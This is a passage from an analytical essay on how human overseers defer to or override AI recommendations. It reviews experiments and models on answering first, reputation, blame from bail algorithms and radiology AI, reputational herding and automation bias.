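Pride is one possible reason, but the radiologists took part anonymously under assigned identifiers, so their reputations were at little risk. Another is effort, since reopening a finished reading takes work, and these radiologists often spent very little time on the AI's answers once they revealed them. They called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% among those who saw its answers from the start. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged (6% against 11%).

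The rule did preserve some independence. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.49 among radiologists who answered first and 0.55 among those who saw the AI's answers immediately. A hospital that wants a second reader to catch the AI's mistakes has some reason to prefer the lower agreement.

### The same flag before and after a video

A larger experiment found a much stronger effect of order. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed 597 people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants talk and then each secretly choose to split a jackpot or try to steal it. Participants watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that the contestant would steal. For four of the clips, one group saw a flag before the clip and another saw it afterward, showing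 that an algorithm had rated the contestant very likely or very unlikely to steal. A control group saw no flags. Three flags in four were right, but participants didn't know this.

| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" flag | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" flag | 37% | 27% | 36% |
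| Accuracy, clips with a "very likely" flag | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy, clips with a "very unlikely" flag | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy, all 20 clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

(The first column gives the control group's answers for the same clips.)

Without flags, people's estimates for the two kinds of clip differed by about 6 percentage points. Flags shown before the clip widened the difference to 38 points, and flags shown after it widened the difference to only 16, so the later flags had roughly a third of the influence. Part of the 59.2% looks like luck, because the group that saw flags first was also about three points more accurate on clips with no flag. Those three points are too few to explain the group's 20-point gain over the control group on clips with a "very likely" flag.

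Serra-Garcia and Gneezy do not report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect flags, so their experiment can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. People who are barely better than chance should generally follow a flag that is right three times in four, and showing them the flag early made them do so.

Participants who saw the flag second had only been asked to think of a guess, not record it, so they could not have lost standing by being seen to reverse themselves. The flags still lost most of their influence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who sees the flag first watches the clip for signs that it is right, while someone who watches the clip first checks the flag against her own impression. Afterwards, 71% of those who saw flags first said they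 had trusted the algorithm or combined it with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw them second.

Earlier experiments on having people answer before seeing the AI's advice gave less consistent results. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, Green and Chen found that requiring a first answer slightly improved predictions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it made people rely less on wrong advice. Another experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, found no difference.

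### How well people reject bad advice

There is only weak evidence that answering first makes people better at telling good advice from bad. If it did, that improvement would justify a lower rate of acceptance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own answer, they were only somewhat selective, adopting its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

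This caution also made people less accurate. In every 34 disagreements, the AI was right in about 21 and the person in about 13, so always switching to the AI's answer would have made people right in 62% of disagreements. Switching at the rates above would make them right in about 52%. Humans could often solve the cases that the first person got wrong and the AI got right: a second person who had not seen the AI's answer chose correctly in 71% of them. But Berger and colleagues had to infer some first answers from people who worked without AI, and they did not compare giving one's own answer first with seeing the AI's answer first.

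In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants judged emergency medical cases from video, and some committed to an answer before an AI recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, 52% of these early answers ended up right, compared with six of the 12 answers (50%) given only after it appeared. Of the 31 early answers that were right at first, 29 stayed right, but only one of the 27 that were wrong was corrected. Participants chose when to answer, so those who waited may have found the case harder.

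Seeing the AI's answer immediately doesn't necessarily make people copy it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, much as Almog's workers did, but saw the AI's answer from the start. They did better with the AI than alone, even when it was less accurate than they were, and they overrode it sensibly. However, they learned the correct answer after every image, which few overseers do, and the study had no group that answered before seeing the AI's answer.

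### What an audience adds to a first answer

The classic evidence on public commitment involves human advisers, not AI. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked 101 students which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials everyone else appeared to choose the same wrong line. Some students answered face to face with the others, who were working for the experimenters. Other students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Deutsch and Gerard also varied whether students wrote down an answer before learning the others' choices, and what happened to the note. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that a student gave the same wrong answer as the others.

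| First answer | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| On a pad, erased after each trial | Not tested | 3.90 |
| On unsigned paper that the student kept and threw away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| On signed paper for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing on the erasable pad prevented about two errors, and using paper instead prevented another two and a half. Signing the paper and handing it in added nothing. This seems to show that an audience for the first answer makes no difference, but Deutsch and Gerard suspected that even students who wrote on unsigned paper felt as if others could see it.

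Comparing the erasable pad with the paper is the most useful way to separate these possibilities. Anchoring, the pull of a number or answer that a person has just considered, should have been equally strong in both groups, because each student's own answer was still in writing when the others' choices appeared. Yet students who used the pad made nearly three times as many errors as those who used the paper. A lasting record apparently made students stick to their answers in a way that anchoring can't explain. However, each group had only 11 students, and the paper also kept their earlier answers in view, which may have reminded them how often they had disagreed with the others.

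Standing firm made these students more accurate because the others were wrong, but it would make them less accurate with an AI that is usually right. Disagreeing face to face was also awkward because the people watching were the ones giving the wrong answers. An overseer who overrides an AI offends nobody, and the manager who reads the log may admire her for it.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

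An overseer might stick to a recorded answer because she expects observers to think less of people who change their minds. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, tested this expectation in an experiment where a "principal" saw two people's estimates and chose one of the two people for another estimation task. Principals were more likely to choose the person whose estimates were more consistent, and people gave more consistent estimates when a principal would be choosing than when nobody would. Anchoring can't explain that difference, since it should occur with or without a principal. They also report that consistency was associated with skill, so principals had some reason to value it.

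Their model shows when this concern would lead someone to keep an answer she no longer believes. A skilled person knows the right answer and never needs to change it. A less skilled person has only an imperfect first impression, and later receives a second piece of evidence that is at least as good. If the two conflict, she keeps her first answer when

α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

where α is the share of people who are skilled, l is the chance that her first answer is right given both pieces of evidence, and β is how much being known as skilled instead of unskilled is worth to her, if a right answer is worth 1.

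Suppose the second piece of evidence is an AI's answer. Half of overseers are skilled, a less skilled one is right 60% of the time on her own, and the AI is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is

l = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

and she will keep her answer if β is at least 0.91. In other words, she will knowingly give the less likely answer if her reputation for skill matters nearly as much to her as being right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, l falls to 0.14 and β must be at least 1.43. Better AI makes it more expensive to cling to a first answer, just as it makes overriding riskier in Weitzner's model.

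In Weitzner's model, the manager never sees the worker's hunch, but in Falk and Zimmermann's, the observer sees both answers and treats a change as a sign of low skill. Their model is closer to a procedure in which the overseer answers before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the observer in their model doesn't learn which answer was correct, and skilled people never have a reason to switch. Real experts are sometimes wrong, and a manager who knows that the AI is more accurate than every radiologist in the department should expect good radiologists to change some of their readings.

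### Whether overseers choose to answer first

None of these studies tests whether overseers choose to answer first in order to look competent. In most of them, the experimenters decided the order. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* could choose when to answer, but their choice doesn't show whom they wanted to impress.

A skilled overseer would have a reason to volunteer to answer before seeing the AI's answer. If she sees the AI's answer first and agrees with it, her manager can't tell whether she worked it out herself, but if her own answer is already on record, she gets the credit. A low-skill worker's first answers would differ from a very accurate AI's much more often, so he would prefer to see the AI's answer first and leave no record of those differences. But if managers came to expect skilled people to answer first, asking to see the AI's answer would look like admitting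 low skill, so he might volunteer as well. He would then have many more disagreements with the AI to resolve in front of his manager.

Overseers may also have good reasons to answer first that are unrelated to looking competent, such as wanting to look at the case with fresh eyes or thinking that patients deserve it. An experimenter could separate these motives by letting overseers choose the order and telling a random half of them that their manager would see their choice.

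### Varying the order and the audience together

Research on AI advice has not yet separated people's tendency to defend a view they have stated from ordinary anchoring. Almog varied who could see how much people relied on the AI, but all his participants answered before seeing its advice. Fogliato and colleagues and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy varied whether people answered before seeing the advice, but not who was watching. Deutsch and Gerard varied both whether people gave a first answer and who could see it, but their advisers were humans who were wrong on purpose.

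The missing experiment would need at least four groups, to vary both whether people answer before seeing the AI's answer and whether a manager sees the record. It would have to measure how often final answers match the AI's, because people who never gave a first answer can't switch. Suppose that in private, people match the AI 80% of the time when they see its answer immediately and 70% when they answer first. If the figures are the same when a manager sees the record, the ten-point gap comes from anchoring, effort and other causes that don't need an audience. If they are 80% and 60%, being watched has doubled the gap.

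Even that result would not show whether people were defending their first answer or avoiding a visible reversal. A fifth group could help distinguish the two. People in this group would answer first, and the manager would see their final answers and the AI's, but never their first ones. If this group matched the AI 70% of the time, as people do in private, hiding the first answers would be enough to remove the extra resistance. If it matched only 60% of the time, the extra resistance would come from the manager seeing the overrides, and hiding the first answers would not help.

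## When following the AI protects the overseer from blame

Almog's freelancers turned down good advice because they wanted to look sure of their own judgement. An overseer who worries more about blame has a reason to accept the AI's advice instead. If she follows it and the result is bad, she can point out that she did what the AI recommended, but if she overrode it, she has to defend the decision alone. This protection from blame can cause over-deference, because it makes a recommendation more attractive to follow without making it more likely to be right.

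### How cover changes a decision

Suppose, as an illustration, that a judge releases a defendant before trial when

p × C < D

where p is the risk that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court, C is what that would cost the judge, and D is what it costs her to keep the defendant in jail. If C is 100 and D is 20, she releases anyone with a risk below 0.20. Now suppose that an algorithm recommends release, and that this removes a third of C because critics will partly blame the algorithm or whoever adopted it. C falls to about 67 and her cut-off rises to 0.30. She will release a defendant with a risk of 0.25 whom she would have detained the day before, although she knows nothing new about him.

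A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect if ignoring it brings extra blame. If the extra blame raises C by half, her cut-off falls to 0.13.

Whether cover makes the judge's decisions worse depends on where her cut-off started. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the public can see a judge's mistake only when she was lenient. McKay describes a Kentucky judge who set bail of $7,500 for a man facing drug and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have stayed out of trouble, so nobody can show that the judge was wrong. Judges in this position probably feel only part of the harm that detention does to defendants and the public. If the full harm is 30 instead of 20, the right cut-off was 0.30 all along and cover moves the judge to it, but if it is 20, the extra releases are over-deference.

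### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a case where judges received a new recommendation but little new information. Court staff in Kentucky already scored each defendant from 0 to 24, using a checklist that included past convictions and missed court dates. In a phone call of a few minutes, an officer could tell the judge whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but not the score itself.

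In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The legislature wanted a big change, since about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases.

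Judges could already learn the risk levels, so if recommendations matter only for the information they provide, this one should have changed nothing. If recommendations reduce blame, lenient bail should have become more common only for defendants covered by the recommendation.

Albright tested this with two comparisons in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The first, differences-in-differences, compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who had a recommendation, with the change among high-risk defendants. This removes the effect of anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more among the defendants with a recommendation, which is about half their starting rate of 31%.

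But low-risk and high-risk defendants differ a lot, and something else might have affected them differently. The second comparison, called differences-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants close to a cut-off. People who score 13 and 14 are much alike, but after June 2011 only those who scored 13 had a recommendation for lenient bail. Judges already treated the two groups differently, because one was labelled "moderate" and the other "high", and because felony convictions were more common just above the line. Albright therefore measured the gap between them before and after the law and took the difference. The table shows the gap in lenient bail, in percentage points, at this cut-off and at the one between low and moderate risk.

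| Gap in lenient bail across the line | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk (label changes) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high risk (label changes, and after the law the recommendation too) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The 6.2 points could still include some effect of new information, because the law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, and some judges had apparently been deciding without it. The gap at the line between low and moderate risk indicates roughly how often judges had used the labels. Only the label changes there, so the gap should have stayed the same if judges had always used them. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, so Albright infers that judges had been using the labels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).

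At the higher line, the label can account for a gap of at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8). A fifth of that, about 1.6 points, may come from judges who started using the labels in June 2011. This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants just above the line, so the recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in these marginal cases.

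The 80% is a rough figure, because the 2.0-point difference behind it is indistinguishable from zero and the data cover less than three months before the law. A second check, which doesn't depend on that figure, uses misdemeanour arrests of people with no risk factors. The label "low risk" gave the judge no new information in these cases, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

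### Whether blame explains the Kentucky result

Albright's comparisons are good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions in some way other than by providing information. The explanation that it reduced blame is an inference, and the direct support for it is anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. In a shorter abstract, Albright doesn't mention liability and concludes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

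Kentucky's judges may simply have thought they ought to follow the legislature's recommendation. They may have taken the law as a sign that jail was more harmful or expensive than they had realised, which raises D instead of lowering C. Or they may have found it easier to accept a default than to justify departing from it.

The results by score don't show whether protection from blame explains the rise in lenient bail. Lenient bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Under the simple rule, protection from blame should matter most for defendants near the judge's cut-off and hardly at all for those with nothing against them. It could still produce a similar rise at every score if judges' cut-offs varied widely, and the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that some judges follow risk tools most of the time and others rarely. But a general habit of following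 recommendations would produce the same pattern.

Judges' deference was limited anyway. After the law, they still required money in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was not to.

Judges also respond to recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which calculation mistakes made some recommended sentences too long or too short, and judges' sentences moved in the same direction. This is over-deference, but concern for reputation may not be the cause, since judges who simply trusted the arithmetic would do the same.

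A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame for a decision she has already made. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that the judges invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly in response to public scrutiny. If a judge mentions the score only when it supports her decision, court records will make her seem to defer to the algorithm even though it had no effect on what she did.

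### Judges close to an election

If blame explains the Kentucky result, recommendations should matter most to judges with the most to lose from being blamed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's election study compares such judges with their colleagues, using 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of the cases, and over the whole period judges released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining.

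The judges who were standing again followed these recommendations more often just before the vote. They may have been deferring to the algorithm, or they may simply have become more severe. In the illustrative rule, an election raises C because a judge might now lose her job over a crime by someone she released. If C rises by half, her cut-off falls from 0.20 to 0.13 whatever the algorithm recommends. The protection from blame that a recommendation to release gives her would only bring the cut-off back to 0.20. She would therefore follow more recommendations to detain and fewer to release, whereas a judge who was deferring to the algorithm would follow more of both. Both explanations predict the main finding, which concerns recommendations to detain.

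Severity seems the more likely explanation, because judges become harsher before elections in other kinds of decisions. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, note that earlier research consistently found longer sentences when elected judges were up for re-election, but it covered only four states. They added seven more and found that the effect varied a good deal, apparently with how common it was to challenge a sitting judge, so judges seem to respond to the actual risk of losing.

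Angelova and colleagues conclude from the steady rate of pretrial misconduct that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively. But the steady rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because extra detentions may have prevented some crimes without noticeably changing it. Suppose judges had detained an extra 10 in every 100 defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. That is only two in every 100 defendants overall. Even if a third of them would have committed a crime or missed court, overall misconduct would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

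### Whether judges would do better to defer

Fear of blame could improve decisions if it stopped judges from making bad overrides, which are common. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people than it would, which is a policy choice, not an error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how the people she detained would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost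 at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a given score. The behaviour of the people those judges released indicates how detained defendants with the same score would have behaved.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. By the same comparison, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, so they could not have been identified by their override rates. They apparently made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances.

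So most of these judges would make fewer mistakes if they overrode the algorithm less, though a few would lose the chance to correct it. But the protection from blame that Albright describes may not reduce mistakes in this way. Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient overall, and a more lenient judge can still release the wrong people. The 90% figure, by contrast, is about how well judges identify the riskier defendants at a given release rate.

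Fear of blame does not seem to have been overwhelming in this city. Judges are most exposed when they release someone against a recommendation to detain, yet they did so in more than half of the cases with that recommendation. One sign that fear mattered is that, after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with that case. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that such events may increase public scrutiny of lenient judges. If so, these judges were overriding the algorithm to avoid blame.

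### Jurors and the missed scan

A doctor who is blamed for an error can be sued for malpractice, and jurors may learn what the AI recommended. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors. In one of two cases, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI.

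| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also found no bleed | 50% |
| It also found no bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Agreeing with the AI gave her little protection unless participants knew that the AI sometimes misses things. Without that knowledge, the fall from 56% to 50% could easily be chance in groups of fewer than 300 people. Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right was much more damaging.

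This gives radiologists a reason to act on an AI's warnings even when they doubt them. Suppose a radiologist cares only about lawsuits and the cost of further tests, and orders a test whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 4%. If a warning raises her chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed from 56% to 74%, she should order the test whenever the chance of a bleed is above 3%. False alarms burden patients with unnecessary tests, but these patients are less likely to sue, and, as in bail decisions, this kind of mistake is much harder to see than a missed bleed.

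A radiologist can reduce the blame she faces for disagreeing with an AI by changing how she reviews the scan. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist still missed the bleed. Mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if she had read it both before and after. The 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of this study, evidently considered how carefully she had worked as well as whether she agreed with the AI.

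Two experiments on cancer treatment give better evidence that an AI's backing protects a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. They varied whether an AI had recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the doctor had accepted its advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the chemotherapy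 dose the patient received.

| Dose the patient received | Had the AI recommended it? | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published average of 60.07 for German doctors is evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

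Among the US public, the AI's backing added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who rejected its advice lost both. When it recommended a non-standard dose, a doctor who accepted its advice gained the 0.42 points but lost the 0.29, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues found no clear difference between accepting and rejecting it. German doctors gave the AI's backing the most weight when the dose was non-standard (0.76 points), but the German public gave it almost none in that case (0.07 points).

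These participants rated reasonableness after reading a short description, which differs from reaching a verdict after a trial. Mock jurors also don't deal with the many cases that never reach court. The experiments are better evidence of how people assign blame than of how much doctors change their decisions to avoid it.

Doctors who worry about legal responsibility may also rely on AI less. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a clinic in Singapore where an AI sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. A doctor could act on the AI's answer immediately or wait for a radiologist's report. The doctors' reasons for not relying on the AI alone included concern about legal responsibility, false alarms, and the AI not taking the patient's history into account. An AI's backing is less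 useful to doctors like these, who can share responsibility for the reading with a specialist.

### When agreement looks like skill

Overseers may agree with an AI's recommendation to look able as well as to avoid blame. Economists call copying others for this reason reputational herding. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the classic model, in which managers decide one after another whether to invest, without knowing how able they are. Able managers all receive the same useful evidence, while the others receive noise that they can't distinguish from evidence. So when two managers agree, that is a sign that both are able.

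Suppose half of managers are able, and that an able manager's evidence is right 80% of the time and a less able manager's 50% of the time. If observers expect two managers to give their honest views, they will judge the second as follows.

| What the second manager did | Chance he is able if he was right | Chance he is able if he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first manager | 65% | 46% |
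| Disagreed with the first manager | 53% | 13% |

If the second manager's own evidence contradicts the first manager's decision, he has no reason to think either of them is more likely to be right. But observers would, on average, put the chance that he is able at 33% if he disagreed and 56% if he agreed, so he copies the first manager. He gains from copying because able managers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, observers would put the chance that he is able at 62% when he was right and 29% when he was wrong, whatever the first manager did, and he would gain nothing by copying.

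An AI can play the first manager's role if skilled overseers tend to make the same mistakes it does. That is plausible for an AI that learned from experts' X-ray readings, since an image that misleads it may well mislead a good radiologist too. It is less plausible for an AI that sometimes fails on cases any competent person would get right. An overseer who follows the AI's recommendation in such a case looks careless, and the AI's agreement doesn't protect her from blame.

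In Weitzner's model, by contrast, overriding can signal skill, because workers know how skilled they are and their mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's. Avery and Chevalier's work links the two results, since managers copied or contradicted others depending on what they knew about their own ability.

Whether reputation favours agreeing or overriding therefore depends on several features of the job.

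| Feature of the job | Favours agreeing with the AI | Favours overriding it |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer knows about her own skill | Little | A lot |
| Mistakes made by the AI and by skilled people | Often the same | Mostly different |
| Decisions that observers examine | Mainly those that ended badly | Ordinary ones as well |
| What observers want to know | Who was at fault | Who is most able |
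| Who stands behind the recommendation | Someone who can share the blame | Nobody whom observers would blame |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The first two come from the models, and nobody seems to have tested them with AI advice. The next two fit the contrast between Almog's evaluators, who saw a worker's whole record, and Bernstein's jurors, who saw a single disaster. But those experiments also differed in many other ways. The last depends largely on Albright's interpretation of what happened in Kentucky.

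The same overseer can feel pressure both to follow the AI and to override it. A radiologist who doubts that a patient has a brain bleed may still order a further test, because the AI flagged one and a miss could lead to a lawsuit. She may also override the AI's description of a harmless cyst, because a mistake there would do little damage and disagreeing with the AI might impress the colleague who reads her report.

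## Looking diligent: fault-finding, accountability and override rates

If a radiologist accepts every AI recommendation, the log of her decisions doesn't show whether she checked each scan and agreed or clicked "approve" without looking. A radiologist who wants to look diligent therefore has a reason to leave visible signs of effort, such as a comment, a longer reading time or an occasional override. Real checking leaves these signs too, but they are easy to fake. The freelancers in Almog's study took slightly longer over their first answers when their reliance on the AI was visible, but they were no more accurate.

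### What a record without overrides reveals

In a hypothetical hospital, half of the reviewers are careful. They catch 60% of the AI's mistakes and never reject a correct recommendation. The other half approve every recommendation without reading it. A manager looks at 100 cases from each reviewer without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

As an AI becomes more accurate, override counts become less useful for telling careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose careless reviewers never override the AI, and a manager initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a careful reviewer overrides 3% of its recommendations on average, she has only about a 5% chance of completing 100 cases without an override (0.97 to the power of 100), so a reviewer with no overrides is almost certainly careless. If the AI is wrong only 0.5%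 of the time and a careful reviewer overrides 0.3% of its recommendations, she has a 74% chance of no overrides in 100 cases. A manager who sees none should still put the chance that she is careful at 43% (0.74/1.74).

In both cases, a single override would prove that a reviewer is careful if careless reviewers never overrode. But a careless reviewer can reject one recommendation at random, and it will almost certainly be a correct one. When a careful reviewer finds no mistakes, the manager's estimate of the chance that she is careful falls from 50% to 43%, so she too is tempted to invent an objection to raise it again. Once enough reviewers override just to look careful, an override proves little, as in Weitzner's model of workers who override to look skilled.

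### Criticism as a way to look clever

Fault-finding can make a person look intelligent as well as diligent. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes a test of this by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". She edited *New York Times* book reviews to make positive and negative versions, then asked people to rate the reviewers' intelligence and competence. They rated the negative reviewers as smarter. An earlier study had found that people gave more negative ratings when they believed their audience had a higher status than they did. Together, the results suggest that people criticise to impress others and that this often works.

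Critics who look clever aren't necessarily better judges. Justin Berg, in the opening chapter of *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, proposes that optimism and benevolence may lead to more accurate evaluations of creative ideas, and offers some initial evidence. If he is right, the people who look cleverest may be the worse judges. However, creative ideas are an unusual case. A harsh judge can easily miss the promise in an unfinished idea, which isn't a risk when the question is whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

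None of this work involved AI, but Amabile's readers were in much the same position as a manager with a log of overrides. They saw a verdict and had no independent way to check it. People also have less reason to hold back when criticising an AI. A harsh review of a colleague's work can make the reviewer seem unkind and turn the colleague against her, while most managers don't worry about an AI's feelings.

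An overseer can criticize an AI's recommendation to look diligent and still follow it. A loan officer can complain that the AI's explanation is vague, ask for another document and then approve its recommendation. This wastes some of the applicant's time but doesn't affect the accuracy of the decision. Overriding the AI to look diligent, however, replaces a recommendation that was probably right.

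### Making people answer for their accuracy

Wanting to look diligent can also make people more diligent. The best evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. This bias causes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid didn't mention it.

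In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people make these errors when working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to steer, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. On six other occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

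Students who had the aid still did better than those who didn't, responding correctly to 89% of events rather than 84%. But in private they deferred to it too much, whereas most participants in judge-advisor experiments discount advice. The difference is probably because checking the aid took students' attention away from steering, while a participant estimating a date has nothing else to do.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. It did when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still presents this kind of accountability as effective, but says greater familiarity with AI doesn't reliably help.

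This seems to conflict with Almog's experiments, in which people did worse when an evaluator could see their reliance on an AI, but the tasks differed. The students in the flight simulator could always find the right answer by checking a gauge, so more effort meant fewer mistakes. Almog's workers had only a blurred photograph, and studying it more closely barely helped. They could also make a better impression on the evaluator by switching to the AI's answer less often.

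Other experiments on accountability and automation are less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, put professional airline pilots in similar situations. Telling the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. Perhaps professionals arrive with a sense of accountability that an experimenter's instructions can't increase. Feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, though, because conscientious pilots might both check more and say they feel accountable.

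In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This is weak evidence, since each of the four groups had only about 13 students. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility didn't help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. A reminder of responsibility is a weak form of accountability, since nobody has to explain their decision.

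### Which audiences improve thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they aren't under pressure to justify something they have already said or done. He thinks most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

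People who know their audience's views can adopt the acceptable answer without thinking it through. If they don't know what the audience wants, their best defence is to anticipate objections from several directions, which requires them to examine the evidence properly.

Real workplaces often fail this test. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information. In auditing, junior staff who knew their supervisor's opinion about whether a company would survive were more likely to provide evidence that agreed with it, according to research by Wilks cited in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023).

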